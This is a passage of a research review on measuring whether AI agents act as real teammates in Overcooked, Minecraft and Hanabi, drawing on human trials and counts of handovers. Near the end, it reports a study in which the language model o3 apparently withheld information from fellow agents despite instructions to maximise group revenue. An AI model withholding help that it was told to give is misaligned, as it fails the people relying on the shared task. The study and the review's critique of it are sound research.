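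The older methods had some advantage in those averages because they had trained on each of the five layouts, while Cross-Environment Co-Play had never seen them. On 100 newly generated kitchens, Cross-Environment Co-Play had the advantage, and the older agents' failure there shows only that an agent trained in one kitchen can't cook in another. The useful comparison on those kitchens is with self-play, which had also trained across many kitchens but still scored lower than Cross-Environment Co-Play.

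An average over whole games can't separate the two explanations, since a collision lowers the score by the same amount either way. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, from 2021, Paul Knott and colleagues proposed a more direct method, modelled on software unit tests. The designer sets up an awkward situation or partner in the game and checks whether the agent does something reasonable. For instance, the designer might place a motionless partner in front of one pot and check whether the agent uses the other. Knott and colleagues used such tests to compare three proposals for making Overcooked agents more robust, and the tests revealed effects that average reward generally did not. The same method could test for some of the behaviours that distinguish a teammate, such as taking up a better plan that no training partner ever offered.

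### Reading a cross-play score

A cross-play score is an agent's average score over a sample of partners. With enough games, it is good evidence that the agent will do about as well with other partners drawn in the same way. Agents trained with the highest-scoring methods are better prepared for unfamiliar partners than self-play agents were. How far these results extend to people depends on how closely people resemble the sampled partners, and trials with people can test this.

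Scores depend heavily on which partners are in the sample. Researchers often measure cross-play by pairing agents from separate runs of one training method, as Zhang and colleagues did in their main comparison, so each method is tested with different partners. Suppose a designer hard-codes the rule "always walk clockwise". Agents from separate runs would then never block each other, and their cross-play score would rise, but they would do as badly as before with a stranger who walks anticlockwise. Testing every method with the same partner, such as an agent trained to imitate human play, avoids this particular problem.

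An agent can also do fairly well by ignoring its partner. Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues warn that training with many partners may produce a policy that works tolerably with everyone because it doesn't depend on its partner. When Carroll and colleagues filtered their recordings of human pairs, they took 180 points in about 1,200 steps as roughly what one person could earn alone in Counter Circuit. Conversely, agents that trained with a competent cloned cook from the start often learned to let the clone do all the work, so Carroll and colleagues had to begin training with self-play on every layout except Forced Coordination, which requires both cooks. In both cases, finding out who helped whom requires looking at the cooks' actions.

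An agent that clearly responds to its partner could be doing so in more than one way. Zhang and colleagues describe a moment in Coordination Ring when the upper pot needs one more onion and the pot on the right needs two. If the partner is well trained, their agent tends to drop its onion in the nearer pot, on the right, where the partner is likely to add the last one. If the partner is a beginner, the agent more often completes the soup in the upper pot itself. A best responder would do this because it predicts that a beginner won't bring the missing onion. An agent that planned for both cooks would do it too, because the best plan for the pair depends on what the weaker cook can manage.

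## Studies in which people played with the agents

People form opinions of an agent and may play differently as a result, for example by giving up on one that keeps getting in the way. Simulated cooks don't form such opinions, so trials with people expose agents to behaviour that human models leave out. Researchers can also ask participants what an agent was like to work with, and their answers don't always match the score.

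### The AssistanceZero trial

Laidlaw and colleagues assigned each of 16 participants a different house to build five times. After a practice round to learn the controls and the house, the participant built it alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with the AssistanceZero assistant and with a human expert, in an order that varied between participants. The expert was Micah Carroll, an experienced Minecraft player who had earlier led the work on Overcooked-AI. Like the two programs, he had to infer the design from what the participant was building. The experimenters told participants nothing about the assistants, including whether the three differed.

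People get quicker at building a house they have built before, which would favour whichever condition came last. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore ordered the conditions using a Latin square, so that each came equally often in each position. After each assisted round, participants rated the assistant's helpfulness out of 5.

| Assistant | Mean rating | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 1.7 | 1.4 to 2.0 |
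| AssistanceZero | 3.1 | 2.7 to 3.5 |
| Human expert | 4.0 | 3.5 to 4.5 |

AssistanceZero's result was about 60 per cent of the way from the fine-tuned assistant's to the expert's. Laidlaw and colleagues call it "nearly as helpful" as the expert in one place but describe a "sizeable gap" in another. The second description fits the numbers better, though the size of the gap is uncertain with only 16 people.

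Participants finished the house in every condition, so Laidlaw and colleagues measured an assistant's help by counting the blocks each participant placed or broke and dividing by the number the same person needed alone. Someone who needed 200 actions alone and 150 with an assistant would score 0.75, while an idle assistant would produce a score near 1. Participants needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone (p below 0.05). The test was one-sided, so it could detect only a reduction. That is defensible when simulations have already predicted a reduction, but a one-sided test is easier to pass than a two-sided one.

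The assistant trained with a single human model, based on recordings of five people, and then helped real people build houses it had never seen. This is good evidence that a best response to a reasonable human model can carry over to people on this task. It is harder to judge from the ratings whether the assistant was also a partner. The expert may have scored higher because he guessed the houses better or because he was better at working with someone, and a question about helpfulness can't separate these explanations.

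### Digging, roofing and taking corrections

Laidlaw and colleagues highlight three behaviours as examples, without counting how often each occurred. One is digging inside the outline of a foundation, which the assistant and the participant finish together in the published videos. A best responder that sees a 0.9 chance that a ground block inside the outline has to go expects to gain $0.9-0.1=0.8$ points by breaking it. A human teammate could break the same block because she thinks of the foundation as a job for two. The builder has done the outline, so she takes on some of the remaining digging as her part.

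The assistant continues the roof while the participant builds something else, which looks more like teamwork because the two divide the labour. A teammate would do this because the house gets finished sooner if each works on a different part. A best responder would also do it, because the rest of the roof has become predictable.

But the participant also had to leave, and presumably did so because the assistant seemed to be managing. The human model used in training never hands over work like this, so much of the coordination in the roof example may have come from the person.

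Participants were particularly impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections, as when it helped to clear the top row of a wall after the participant broke one block. With invented numbers, suppose that the row has ten blocks and that the assistant starts out 80 per cent sure they belong there. Suppose also that a person would break one of them 2 per cent of the time if the row is right and 30 per cent of the time if it is wrong. After seeing one broken, the probability that the row is right falls to

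$$\frac{0.8\times0.02}{0.8\times0.02+0.2\times0.30}\approx0.21.$$

Breaking each of the nine remaining blocks is now worth about $0.79-0.21=0.58$ points, or 5.2 in total. A teammate would break the same nine blocks, but more likely because she took the broken block as a message that the walls are too high and felt responsible for clearing up her own mistake.

A staged situation might distinguish the two explanations. Suppose two jobs remain, and the participant walks up to one, stops and waits for the assistant to do it. An agent that had learned from a partner who never waits for help would probably expect her to start that job herself and go to the other one. A teammate who took the pause as a request would do the job beside her. Participants in the trial were building their houses, so the trial included no such test.

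### Scores and ratings in Overcooked

Researchers have tested Overcooked agents with people from the start. Carroll and colleagues found that agents trained with the cloned cook were better partners for people than agents trained through self-play, though the difference was smaller than in their simulations. In 2021, Strouse and colleagues reported that fictitious co-play agents scored higher with people than agents trained by the comparison methods, and that people strongly preferred the fictitious co-play agents. Later studies have also measured both the score and people's opinion of the agent.

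Chaudhary and colleagues recruited 40 people online to test GOAT, their method of training agents with adversarially chosen partners. Each person played six rounds, one with GOAT and one with each of five comparison agents, in random order. The study used two kitchens, Counter Circuit and Multi-Strategy Counter. The second offers both onions and tomatoes, so the players also have to agree on a recipe. If the rounds were split evenly between the kitchens, each agent played about 20 in each.

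In Multi-Strategy Counter, GOAT scored 38 per cent more than the previous best method, GAMMA, which uses a similar generative model without the adversary. In Counter Circuit, the easier kitchen, GOAT's score did not differ significantly from that of GAMMA or an agent trained with a maximum-entropy population. Chaudhary and colleagues think all three were close to the highest possible score there. GOAT had done significantly better than both in both kitchens when its partner was a clone of human play, so its advantage in Counter Circuit was larger in simulation than with people.

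The reported p-values seem far too small for a study of 40 people. The p-value for GOAT against one rival in Multi-Strategy Counter is about $10^{-180}$. A t-test on a few dozen games could hardly produce one that small, so the analysis may have treated many moments within each game as independent observations. The 38 per cent gain may be real, but these p-values are a poor guide to how likely it is to recur with other people.

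Participants also rated whether each agent adapted to them, seemed human-like and was frustrating. They tended to see GOAT as more adaptable in the harder kitchen, but its frustration ratings were similar to those of the other agents, even though it scored considerably higher.

The trial of *CooT*, which adapts using records of recent games, gave people and agents more time to adjust. Each of the 36 participants played eight rounds in a row with each of four agents in Coordination Ring. Neither the participants nor the experimenters knew which agent was playing. The last column shows how many participants chose each agent as the best.

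| Agent | Mean return | Collaboration rating | Adaptivity rating | Chosen as best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 51.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 5 |
| Maximum-entropy population | 53.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 8 |
| Hidden-utility self-play | 40.5 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 5 |
| CooT | 63.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 18 |

The agents ranked differently with people than with simulated partners in the same kitchen. Hidden-utility self-play and the maximum-entropy agent narrowly beat CooT with simulated partners, and the clone came well behind. With people, the clone did about as well as the maximum-entropy agent, and hidden-utility self-play came last. The simulated partners had unusual private rewards, so a method that copes well with them may have no advantage with ordinary players.

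Participants' collaboration ratings reflected something about how the agents played that the return didn't measure. The clone and the maximum-entropy agent earned nearly the same return, but people rated the clone 1.4 points lower. Hidden-utility self-play earned a lower return than the clone, but participants still rated it higher.

CooT was trained only to predict what a best responder would do, and half of the participants chose it as their best partner. So an agent can earn the highest rating for collaboration without being trained to find the best plan for the pair.

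Participants mentioned explicit adaptation nine times in their comments on CooT, more than for any other agent, and often wrote that its coordination improved as they played. But they also had eight rounds to learn the agent's habits, and a person who has learned to keep out of an agent's way may feel that the agent has improved. The other three agents carried nothing over from one game to the next, so any improvement with them would have come from the person. Subtracting that improvement from the improvement with CooT would give a rough measure of how much CooT contributed.

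### Choosing how a partner behaves

McDonald and Gonzalez varied how much people knew about an agent's behaviour and how much control they had over it, which makes their study useful for interpreting ratings. They trained one network with private rewards for filling the pot, putting soup in dishes and delivering it. The training program drew new values for these rewards at the start of each game, so the network learned many styles of play and could switch between them on request.

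In the first experiment, with 59 people, all the private rewards were set to zero and participants saw no controls. Each person played pairs of 45-second rounds, one with the adjustable agent and one with a self-play agent, and then said which agent they preferred. In four of the five original kitchens, the adjustable agent scored higher and more people preferred it. The exception was Forced Coordination, where one cook does all three jobs that the private rewards affect, so varying those rewards had given the other cook little useful practice.

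McDonald and Gonzalez's second experiment had 116 participants, who earned a bonus for every dish. They played with the same network in three conditions. In one, they chose whether to encourage or discourage two of the agent's actions, delivering dishes and putting onions in the pot. In another, they could see these settings but not change them, and in the third, the settings were hidden. After each round, participants rated on a 21-step scale how far they agreed that the agent was predictable, enjoyable to work with and "effective as a teammate".

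The table shows how much each change was associated with higher ratings when the other factors, including the score and the settings, were held constant.

| Change | Predictable | Effective | Enjoyable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing fixed settings instead of having them hidden | +1.76 | +0.39 (not significant) | +0.18 (not significant) |
| Choosing the settings instead of having them hidden | +2.09 | +1.55 | +1.39 |
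| One more dish delivered | +0.90 | +1.25 | +1.23 |

Knowing the settings made the agent seem more predictable, but people rated it as a more effective teammate only when they had chosen the settings themselves. Having that control raised the rating slightly more than an extra dish did. When participants could pick a partner for a final round, most picked the one they could control. In three kitchens, participants tended to encourage one job and discourage the other, even though other settings scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez take this as a sign that people will give up some performance for predictability.

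These results weaken the case for using such ratings as a test of partnership. Choosing an agent's habits before a round made it seem a better teammate, even though this is closer to adjusting a tool than to agreeing on a plan with someone. The network made decisions the same way in all three conditions. The ratings therefore reflect the person's situation as well as the agent's ability, and are weak evidence of how the agent reasons.

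### What people do to make up for a weak partner

A good score with a person is also ambiguous, because people often adapt more than the agent does, and this can hide most of the agent's faults. Participants walk around an agent that doesn't move, take over jobs it leaves undone, and stop putting onions on a counter where it never picks them up.

A team's score doesn't show how much the agent helped or hindered its partner. Suppose a participant would deliver six soups alone, and she and an agent deliver seven together. The agent may have stayed out of her way and delivered one, or it may have delivered four while she lost time dodging it and delivered only three. The Minecraft trial limits this problem by comparing each person with her own solo performance, but the GOAT, CooT and controllable-partner trials paired people with an agent in every scored round. Even a solo round would show only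 whether the agent added anything overall, not how much it got in the way.

Short sessions also favour agents that make a decent first impression. In 45 seconds, a participant can tell whether an agent blocks the corridor, but can hardly tell whether it would keep to an arrangement if a better opportunity came up. Even CooT's participants had only eight rounds with each agent. None of these trials changed the goal halfway or put a partner in a difficulty that was new to the agent.

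### A learned partner that people disliked

In Hanabi, one player is less able to do everything alone, because players depend on each other's hints. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) asked whether deep reinforcement learning could produce a better partner than hand-written rules. Participants played one series of games with a learned agent trained with other-play and another with a rule-based program, without being told which was which.

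Team scores did not differ significantly between the learned agent and the rule-based program, but people clearly preferred the rule-based program. According to MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*, participants found the learned agent unpredictable, unreliable and untrustworthy, and disliked playing with it even when the team scored well.

One likely reason is that a hint in Hanabi is useful only if the partner understands why it was given. If a person hints at a red card to mean "play this" and the agent discards it, the team may recover, but the person no longer knows how to hint next time. The rule-based program used common human conventions, so its moves were easier to interpret. Other-play removes codes that depend on arbitrary labels, but agents can still settle on conventions that people don't share.

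The rule-based program followed conventions from its programmers that make sense to people, so people's preference for it isn't evidence that it was reasoning about the team. A good partner in Hanabi may need to be easy to understand, but a program can achieve that by following a fixed set of rules.

A larger study also found that the score is a weak guide to which agents people prefer. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) first had Hanabi agents play one another and measured their behaviour in various ways. Then 241 people played with a selection of them. According to the abstract, the diversity of an agent's actions and its ability to work with other AI agents both predicted people's preferences better than the final score did. Cross-play among agents may therefore help predict which ones people will like, as well as which will score well.

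Most of these studies lack a comparison with pairs of human players. When participants rate an agent 3.1 for adaptivity, it would help to know how they would rate a human stranger. The human expert in Minecraft provides such a comparison, and he averaged only 4.0 out of 5. For Hanabi, *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports an average of 17 points for pairs of people on a popular website and 15 for the best rule-based agents playing with people. These figures come from different groups of players, so the two-point gap is only a rough indication.

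*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) uses a better design. In one of its studies, 94 people each played two rounds of Hanabi with another person, two with a rule-based agent and two with a learned one. The study helped to develop questionnaires that measure how cooperative a partner seems and how far people feel part of a team. Because the same people rated all three kinds of partner, researchers can tell whether an agent is rated lower than a human or whether participants give every partner low ratings. The questionnaires still measure how the partnership seems to the participant, so a good best responder might score well on them.

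### How people treat a benevolent machine

A partnership can also fail because of how the person treats the agent. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments in which people played economic games with either another person or an AI agent. In the first four, the AI imitated the choices of human players, and the experimenters told participants that it was being developed to reason much as people do.

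The clearest result comes from the Trust game, which had 403 participants. The first player can end the game at once, leaving both players with 30 points, or hand the decision to the second player. The second player, who knows that her partner has trusted her, then chooses between 70 points each and 100 for herself with nothing for her partner. Each point was worth two cents, so sharing cost the second player 60 cents.

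| Game and role | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 74% | 78% |
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% |

Participants expected AI agents to cooperate about as often as human partners, so distrust doesn't explain the difference. They were more willing to take advantage of an AI agent. Among participants who expected their partner to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 71 per cent cooperated when the partner was a person and 54 per cent when it was an AI agent. Participants also reported feeling guilty about exploiting people but not AI agents.

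The Stag Hunt is closest to the games with a shared reward, because a player who expects her partner to cooperate earns most by cooperating too. In that game, the difference between human and AI partners was not significant. In Overcooked and Minecraft, neither player can gain points at the other's expense, but a participant can still exploit the agent by leaving it the work. The score doesn't measure effort, so a participant who lets the agent fetch every onion gets the same points for less work. On Gilbert's account of acting together, she would owe a partner some explanation for that, but many people in the Trust game evidently didn't think they owed an AI agent much.

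Later studies suggest that this attitude depends on the circumstances. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* found that people do not exploit algorithms in all cultures. In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023) told some of their 1,198 participants that a person would receive the machine's earnings. Those participants treated the machine considerably better than participants who knew that nobody would benefit. Nobody benefits from the agents' share of the reward in Overcooked and Minecraft either, since it is only a number used in training.

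An agent's behaviour also affects whether people cooperate with it. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, people exchanged messages with a partner before deciding whether to cooperate, and knew whether it was a person or a machine. They cooperated with fair language-model agents about as often as with people, but less often with agents that nearly always cooperated. An assistant trained to raise the joint score whatever its partner contributes is more like the agents that nearly always cooperated, and people may leave the work to it.

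## Measurements of who helped whom

Earlier studies of Overcooked used the record of the game to count each cook's useful actions or time how long each one stood idle. Those figures can show that both cooks were busy, but cooks can be busy without helping each other. Biswas and colleagues count the times when one player's action makes the other's possible, which is closer to measuring teamwork. They tested agents from four of the training methods described earlier: COLE, maximum-entropy population training (MEP), hidden-utility self-play (HSP) and fictitious co-play (FCP).

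### Following one onion

The measure uses STRIPS, a notation that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson introduced in 1971 for planning by computer. It describes a situation as a list of facts, such as "the counter is empty". Each action $a$ has preconditions $\mathrm{pre}(a)$, the facts that must hold before anyone can take it, and effects $\mathrm{add}(a)$, the facts that it makes true. A third list gives the facts that it makes false. Two actions by different players form an interdependence when the earlier one supplies what the later one needs:

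$$\mathrm{add}(a_j^{t})\subseteq\mathrm{pre}(a_i^{t+k}),\qquad i\neq j.$$

Player $j$ is the giver and player $i$ the receiver, and every such pair of actions involves a particular object. Here is the life of one onion in Counter Circuit, with made-up timings:

| Step | Action | What it needs | What it makes true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Giver puts an onion on the counter | Giver holds the onion; the counter is empty | The onion is on the counter |
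| 15 | Receiver picks it up | The onion is on the counter; receiver's hands are empty | Receiver holds the onion |
| 19 | Receiver puts it in the pot | Receiver holds the onion; the pot has room | The onion is in the pot |
| 58 | Receiver serves the soup | Receiver holds the finished soup | The soup is served |

The giver's action at step 12 creates a condition that the receiver needs at step 15, so the two actions form an interdependence. Read literally, the formula requires the receiver to need every effect of the giver's action. It would therefore exclude this case if the list of effects also recorded that the giver's hands are now empty. The procedure that Biswas and colleagues published requires only one effect to match.

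An interdependence is constructive if it is also goal-reaching and non-looping. It is goal-reaching if the object ends up as part of the goal, as this onion does when the soup is served. It is non-looping if the giver never gets the object back in the same state and the receiver had not held it in that state before. Without this second condition, two agents could raise the count by passing one onion back and forth. The onion in the table meets both conditions, so it adds one to the count. It would have added nothing if time had run out while the soup was still boiling.

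The non-looping condition can exclude real help. Biswas and colleagues describe a search-and-rescue game in which a nurse hands her medical kit to a police officer to free her hands, then later takes it back and treats a victim with it. The kit has returned to its owner unchanged, so the exchange counts as a loop. They suggest recording in the kit's state that the nurse had passed it on temporarily, so that its state after the exchange differs from its state before. This requires someone to decide which exchanges are useful before the counting starts.

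### A partner that always offers

Biswas and colleagues first paired each agent with a scripted cook in Counter Circuit, where cooperation is optional. The scripted cook followed the quicker method that Carroll and colleagues described and kept putting onions on the central counter. The agent's part was to pick them up, fill the pot and serve the soup. Biswas and colleagues counted an offer each time the scripted cook put down something the agent could use. The table gives averages over 50 runs.

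| Agent | Score | Constructive interdependencies | Number if both had followed the method | Offers ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 36.0 | 0.60 | 4.43 | 89% |
| MEP | 43.3 | 0.83 | 6.59 | 76% |
| HSP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| FCP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The paper gives MEP's count as 1.83 in the text but 0.83 in the table. This report uses 0.83, though both figures are far below 6.59.

The fourth column is harder to interpret. The number of onions two cooks could pass if both followed the method should depend only on the kitchen and the time available. Yet it differs between COLE and MEP, and it is zero for the two agents that served nothing. It may be the number of handovers needed for the soups each pair delivered. At the usual 20 points a soup, MEP's pairs delivered about 2.2 soups, which take 6.5 onions. COLE's figure fits this reading less well, since its 1.8 soups would have taken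 5.4 onions. If this reading is roughly right, the column understates what good teamwork could have achieved.

HSP and FCP served no soup with the scripted cook, which is worse than if they had ignored it. Both can cook in this kitchen, since HSP scored 120 and FCP scored 60 when paired with copies of themselves. Something about the scripted cook, perhaps where it stood or how it filled the counter, stopped them from doing even the work they could do alone.

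When paired with its own copy, COLE scored 120, or six soups, with 10.23 constructive interdependencies, so more than half of the 18 onions may have changed hands. COLE had therefore learned to pass objects over a counter and pick them up, but it hardly ever did so with the scripted cook. HSP also scored 120 with its copy, but with only 1.82 constructive interdependencies, so two cooks can get the same score whether they often pass each other ingredients or mostly work separately.

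### The same agents with people

For the human study, Biswas and colleagues recruited 36 students, five of whom took part in a pilot. Nearly two-thirds had never played Overcooked. Each participant played 16 one-minute rounds with different agents, in the Counter Circuit layout and in Forced Coordination, where neither cook can make soup alone. The table shows the averages. The figures per soup are calculated from them at 20 points a soup.

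| Kitchen and agent | Score | Constructive interdependencies | Per soup | People's offers left unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit, COLE | 76.2 | 1.89 | 0.5 | 70% |
| Counter Circuit, MEP | 50.0 | 0.92 | 0.4 | 82% |
| Counter Circuit, HSP | 41.1 | 1.38 | 0.7 | 81% |
| Counter Circuit, FCP | 22.6 | 0.97 | 0.9 | 98% |
| Forced Coordination, COLE | 56.9 | 11.37 | 4.0 | 38% |
| Forced Coordination, MEP | 44.1 | 8.69 | 3.9 | 40% |
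| Forced Coordination, HSP | 60.6 | 12.05 | 4.0 | 41% |
| Forced Coordination, FCP | 35.3 | 7.06 | 4.0 | 37% |

The agents left 70 to 98 per cent of people's offers unused in Counter Circuit and 37 to 41 per cent in Forced Coordination. The score correlated strongly with the number of constructive interdependencies in Forced Coordination (0.81) but only weakly in Counter Circuit (0.19). Biswas and colleagues conclude that the score is a reasonable stand-in for cooperation when the task requires cooperation, but a poor one otherwise.

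The second half of that conclusion is well supported, but the first half is true almost by construction. Every soup in Forced Coordination requires four handovers across the counter (three onions and a dish), and the table shows almost exactly four per soup for every agent. The handover count therefore adds little information beyond the score. An agent that moved objects across the counter by rote would get the same ratio as a devoted teammate, so the high counts in this kitchen are no evidence that the agents became more cooperative when they needed to be.

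The figures for FCP in Counter Circuit also show why the direction of help matters. FCP used fewer than 2 per cent of people's offers, yet its teams averaged about one constructive interdependence per round. In most of these, the person must have picked up something the agent had put down. The total alone doesn't show that the cooperation came mainly from the human receiver. Biswas and colleagues make this clear by also reporting the share of offers accepted.

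Participants rated their partners more favorably than the counts would suggest. After rounds in Counter Circuit, they gave an average of 3.33 out of 5 to the statement that their partner had responded to their attempts to work together, and 3.31 to the statement that it had tried to work with them, both slightly above the neutral 3. The differences from neutral were statistically significant, but the test treated 169 ratings as independent when each participant had given several. Biswas and colleagues take the mismatch as a warning about relying on ratings. It could also mean that participants noticed help that the counts leave out, such as an agent stepping aside in the corridor.

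### How training can miss the better method

All four training methods reward agents for making soup, and passing onions over the counter should help them make more. Biswas and colleagues attribute the agents' failure to learn this to what earlier researchers called a shadowed equilibrium. A good joint solution exists, but agents that are still learning rarely discover how good it is, because it works only when both agents do their part.

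Suppose two cooks earn 60 points if each carries onions to the pots alone, 80 if one passes onions across the counter and the other takes them, and 30 if only one uses the counter, because that cook's time is wasted. Let $p$ be the probability that the partner takes onions from the counter. Passing is then worth $80p+30(1-p)$ points and carrying is worth $30p+60(1-p)$, so passing is better only if $p$ is above 0.375. An untrained partner moves more or less at random, so it will rarely pick up an onion, walk to a pot and put it in. If it does this 5 per cent of the time, passing is worth 32.5 points and carrying is worth 58.5.

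Training therefore discourages passing. Once the learner stops passing, its partner finds no onions on the counter and can't learn to use them, so $p$ stays low. Each cook's behavior is then a best response to the other's, and the pair remains at 60 points. Agents can't settle into this pattern in Forced Coordination, where cooks who don't use the counter earn nothing.

The explanation is plausible, but training doesn't always miss the method, as COLE's games with its copy show. In preliminary runs, Biswas and colleagues tried paying agents for it directly. They trained FCP, MEP and HSP agents for 5 million steps with the reward

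$$r=r_{\text{task}}+\alpha\,r_{\text{teaming}},$$

where $r_{\text{teaming}}$ counts constructive interdependencies and $\alpha$ was 0.3. If a soup was worth the usual 20 points, passing all three of its onions would have added only 0.9. Even so, the number of constructive interdependencies rose steadily in all three cases, while it hardly changed for agents trained on the task reward alone. The score was about the same with and without the bonus.

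Biswas and colleagues see the unchanged score as good news, because the agents became more cooperative without scoring lower. But the unchanged score also raises doubt about the shadowed equilibrium. If agents had been missing a much better way to make soup, their scores should have risen when the bonus led them to it. The agents may have needed more training to get good at passing onions, or passing may be no faster for cooks that already carry onions efficiently. The results are all training curves, so they don't show whether these agents would accept more offers from people. An agent that passes onions because each one earns a bonus is still maximising a reward, and the bonus gives it no reason to help in ways that aren't counted.

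### What an unused onion can mean

An agent may be right to leave an onion on the counter, since going back for it would waste time if the agent is already carrying one to the pot or the pot is full. In Biswas and colleagues' human study, the best teams with COLE, HSP and FCP had more constructive interdependencies per soup than the average team with the same agent, while the best teams with MEP had slightly fewer. This suggests that passing objects probably helped somewhat, but a few top teams are too small a sample to be sure. With the scripted cook, HSP and FCP ignored every offer and scored nothing, so ignoring the offers was certainly not efficient.

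Some of the onions counted as offers may not have been meant for the partner. A person in Counter Circuit who puts down an onion just to free her hands for a dish is still counted as making an offer, and beginners probably do this often. In Forced Coordination, the shared counter is the only way to get an object across, so putting something there is much more likely to be a real offer. This could explain part of the difference in unused offers between the two kitchens. The scripted cook's onions were always meant for its partner, and the agents ignored at least three-quarters of those.

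Another possibility is that the agents were in an unfamiliar state, which Gessler and colleagues blame for most failures with new partners in these kitchens. An agent whose training partners carried their own onions has seldom seen a row of onions on the central counter. The zero scores of HSP and FCP fit this explanation well. COLE's behaviour fits it less obviously, since COLE had handled onions on the counter when paired with a copy of itself, but the scripted cook may have left them in different places or at different times.

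An experimenter could test this explanation by adding states with onions on the counter to an agent's training, without rewarding cooperation. If the agent then took the scripted cook's onions, unfamiliarity would have been the main obstacle. The experimenter could also put each offered onion in the agent's hands. If the agent carried it to the pot, it could use an onion but not accept one. If it wandered about, it would lack the skill to use an onion it was already holding.

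Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, ran an experiment of this type with language models. Ten copies of a model each needed information that other copies held, and sharing it carried no penalty. The instructions told every copy to maximise the group's revenue, but each copy's earnings depended only on the tasks it submitted. OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, reached 95 per cent of the best possible result when a program answered all requests for information, but only 15 per cent when a program made all the requests and o3 had to answer them. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3 was competent but withheld information.

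Even this design may not fully separate unwillingness from incompetence. In the ordinary game, the smaller o3-mini answered 95 per cent of requests and reached 50 per cent of the best result, but it reached only 17 per cent when a program made the requests for it. An unwilling model should not do worse when help is requested more thoroughly. The many automatic requests may have been hard to handle, in which case the test partly measured incompetence. The same caution would apply to filling an agent's hands with onions in Overcooked, because that also changes the situation the agent has to deal with.

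The measure also misses help that doesn't involve passing an object. Two cooks who each look after one pot and keep out of each other's way may be using the kitchen as well as possible, but their count would be zero. Biswas and colleagues say they measure only cases in which one action leads to another, and leave out teamwork in which people's separate contributions simply add up. A cook who backs out of a corridor does enable her partner's next step, but the goal-reaching condition would exclude this because the empty floor never becomes part of a soup. They apply the condition more loosely in the search-and-rescue game, where a firefighter who puts out a fire so that a nurse can treat a victim faster gets credit, even though the goal is to treat the victim, not to put out the fire.

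An unused onion, whatever the reason for it, is not evidence that an agent is best responding rather than acting as a teammate. If taking the onion would have raised the score, an agent that left it failed to make the best response to its partner, and also failed to show the responsiveness that Bratman requires of people acting together. High counts are just as ambiguous, because a best responder trained with partners that pass onions would collect them all. The counts do show that an agent can score well while making very little use of what its partner does, even if it was built with a method designed for unfamiliar partners. It is uncertain how far this extends to other tasks, because the evidence comes from two kitchens that differ in more than whether they require cooperation.

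### Counting deliveries

A simpler approach is to count who completed a particular job. McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) did this in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* to demonstrate their software for running experiments with people and agents. They trained one agent by self-play in Cramped Room and had each participant play 20 episodes with it. After excluding inactive participants, they had 23. Another 18 pairs of people played together for comparison.

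Pairs of people improved steadily, while human-agent teams delivered about as many soups at the end as at the start. In the human-agent teams, however, people made a growing share of the deliveries. The agent's policy was fixed throughout, so this change must have begun with the people. McDonald and Gonzalez suggest that participants preferred serving soup to filling pots, and that the agent could do most of the work anyway, which hid whatever they had learned.

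Counting deliveries gives all the credit to whoever delivers the soup. If the agent puts in three onions and the person carries the soup to the serving counter, the person gets one delivery and the agent none. A rise in people's share of deliveries may therefore mean that they took over the work, or that they and the agent settled into a sensible division of it. The count of constructive interdependencies, by contrast, ignores work that each cook does alone. The two measures together would give a better picture than either alone. McDonald and Gonzalez present the study as a proof of concept, and it is best read as showing that contributions can shift while the score stays flat.

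### Asking for help and answering

In the studies so far, a researcher has to guess whether an agent left an onion on the counter for its partner. *Collab-Overcooked* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this guesswork by letting agents ask for help. The benchmark has 30 cooking tasks for two language-model agents, a chef and an assistant, whose equipment is on opposite sides of a counter. Only one of them knows the recipe. An agent that wants help must request the exact actions it wants from its partner, such as picking up an apple and putting it on the counter.

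Sun and colleagues wrote out the correct sequences of actions for each task and score an agent by how well its own actions match the closest one:

$$\mathrm{TES}=\max_{g}\frac{(1+\beta^{2})\,D_g}{m_g+\beta^{2}n}.$$

Here $m_g$ is the length of the correct sequence $g$, $n$ is the number of actions the agent has taken, and $D_g$ is how many of them match $g$ in the right order. The constant $\beta$, set to 0.95, controls the penalty for unnecessary actions. Suppose the assistant should pick up an apple and then put it on the counter. After it picks up the apple, its score is $1.9025/2.9025\approx0.66$. Putting the apple on the counter would raise the score to 1, while putting it in the blender would lower it to 0.5.

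A request counts as correct if carrying it out would raise the partner's score, and a response counts as correct if it raises the responding agent's score. A model's initiating capability is its number of correct requests divided by the number of collaborations the task requires, and its responding capability is the same ratio for correct responses. In the example, a chef who asked for the apple in the blender would fail at initiating, and an assistant who obeyed would fail at responding, even though the chef made the mistake.

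Sun and colleagues tested ten language models, all from early 2025 or before. Most of the larger models were better at responding than at initiating, which the researchers attribute to their training in following instructions. The best model, GPT-4o, completed 94 per cent of the easiest tasks and 4 per cent of the hardest, while ten human participants were nearly perfect at every level. Models did well on the first collaboration in a task and worse on later ones. Most of this drop disappeared when the researchers moved a later collaboration to the beginning, so the models had evidently lost track of the task rather than become less willing to help.

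Unlike a team's score or a count of handovers, these scores show which half of an exchange breaks down. However, they depend on a complete list of correct sequences, so an agent would lose points for using a good method missing from the list. The tasks also can't be done alone, as in Forced Coordination, so success doesn't show whether an agent would cooperate if it had a choice.

### Results with newer language models

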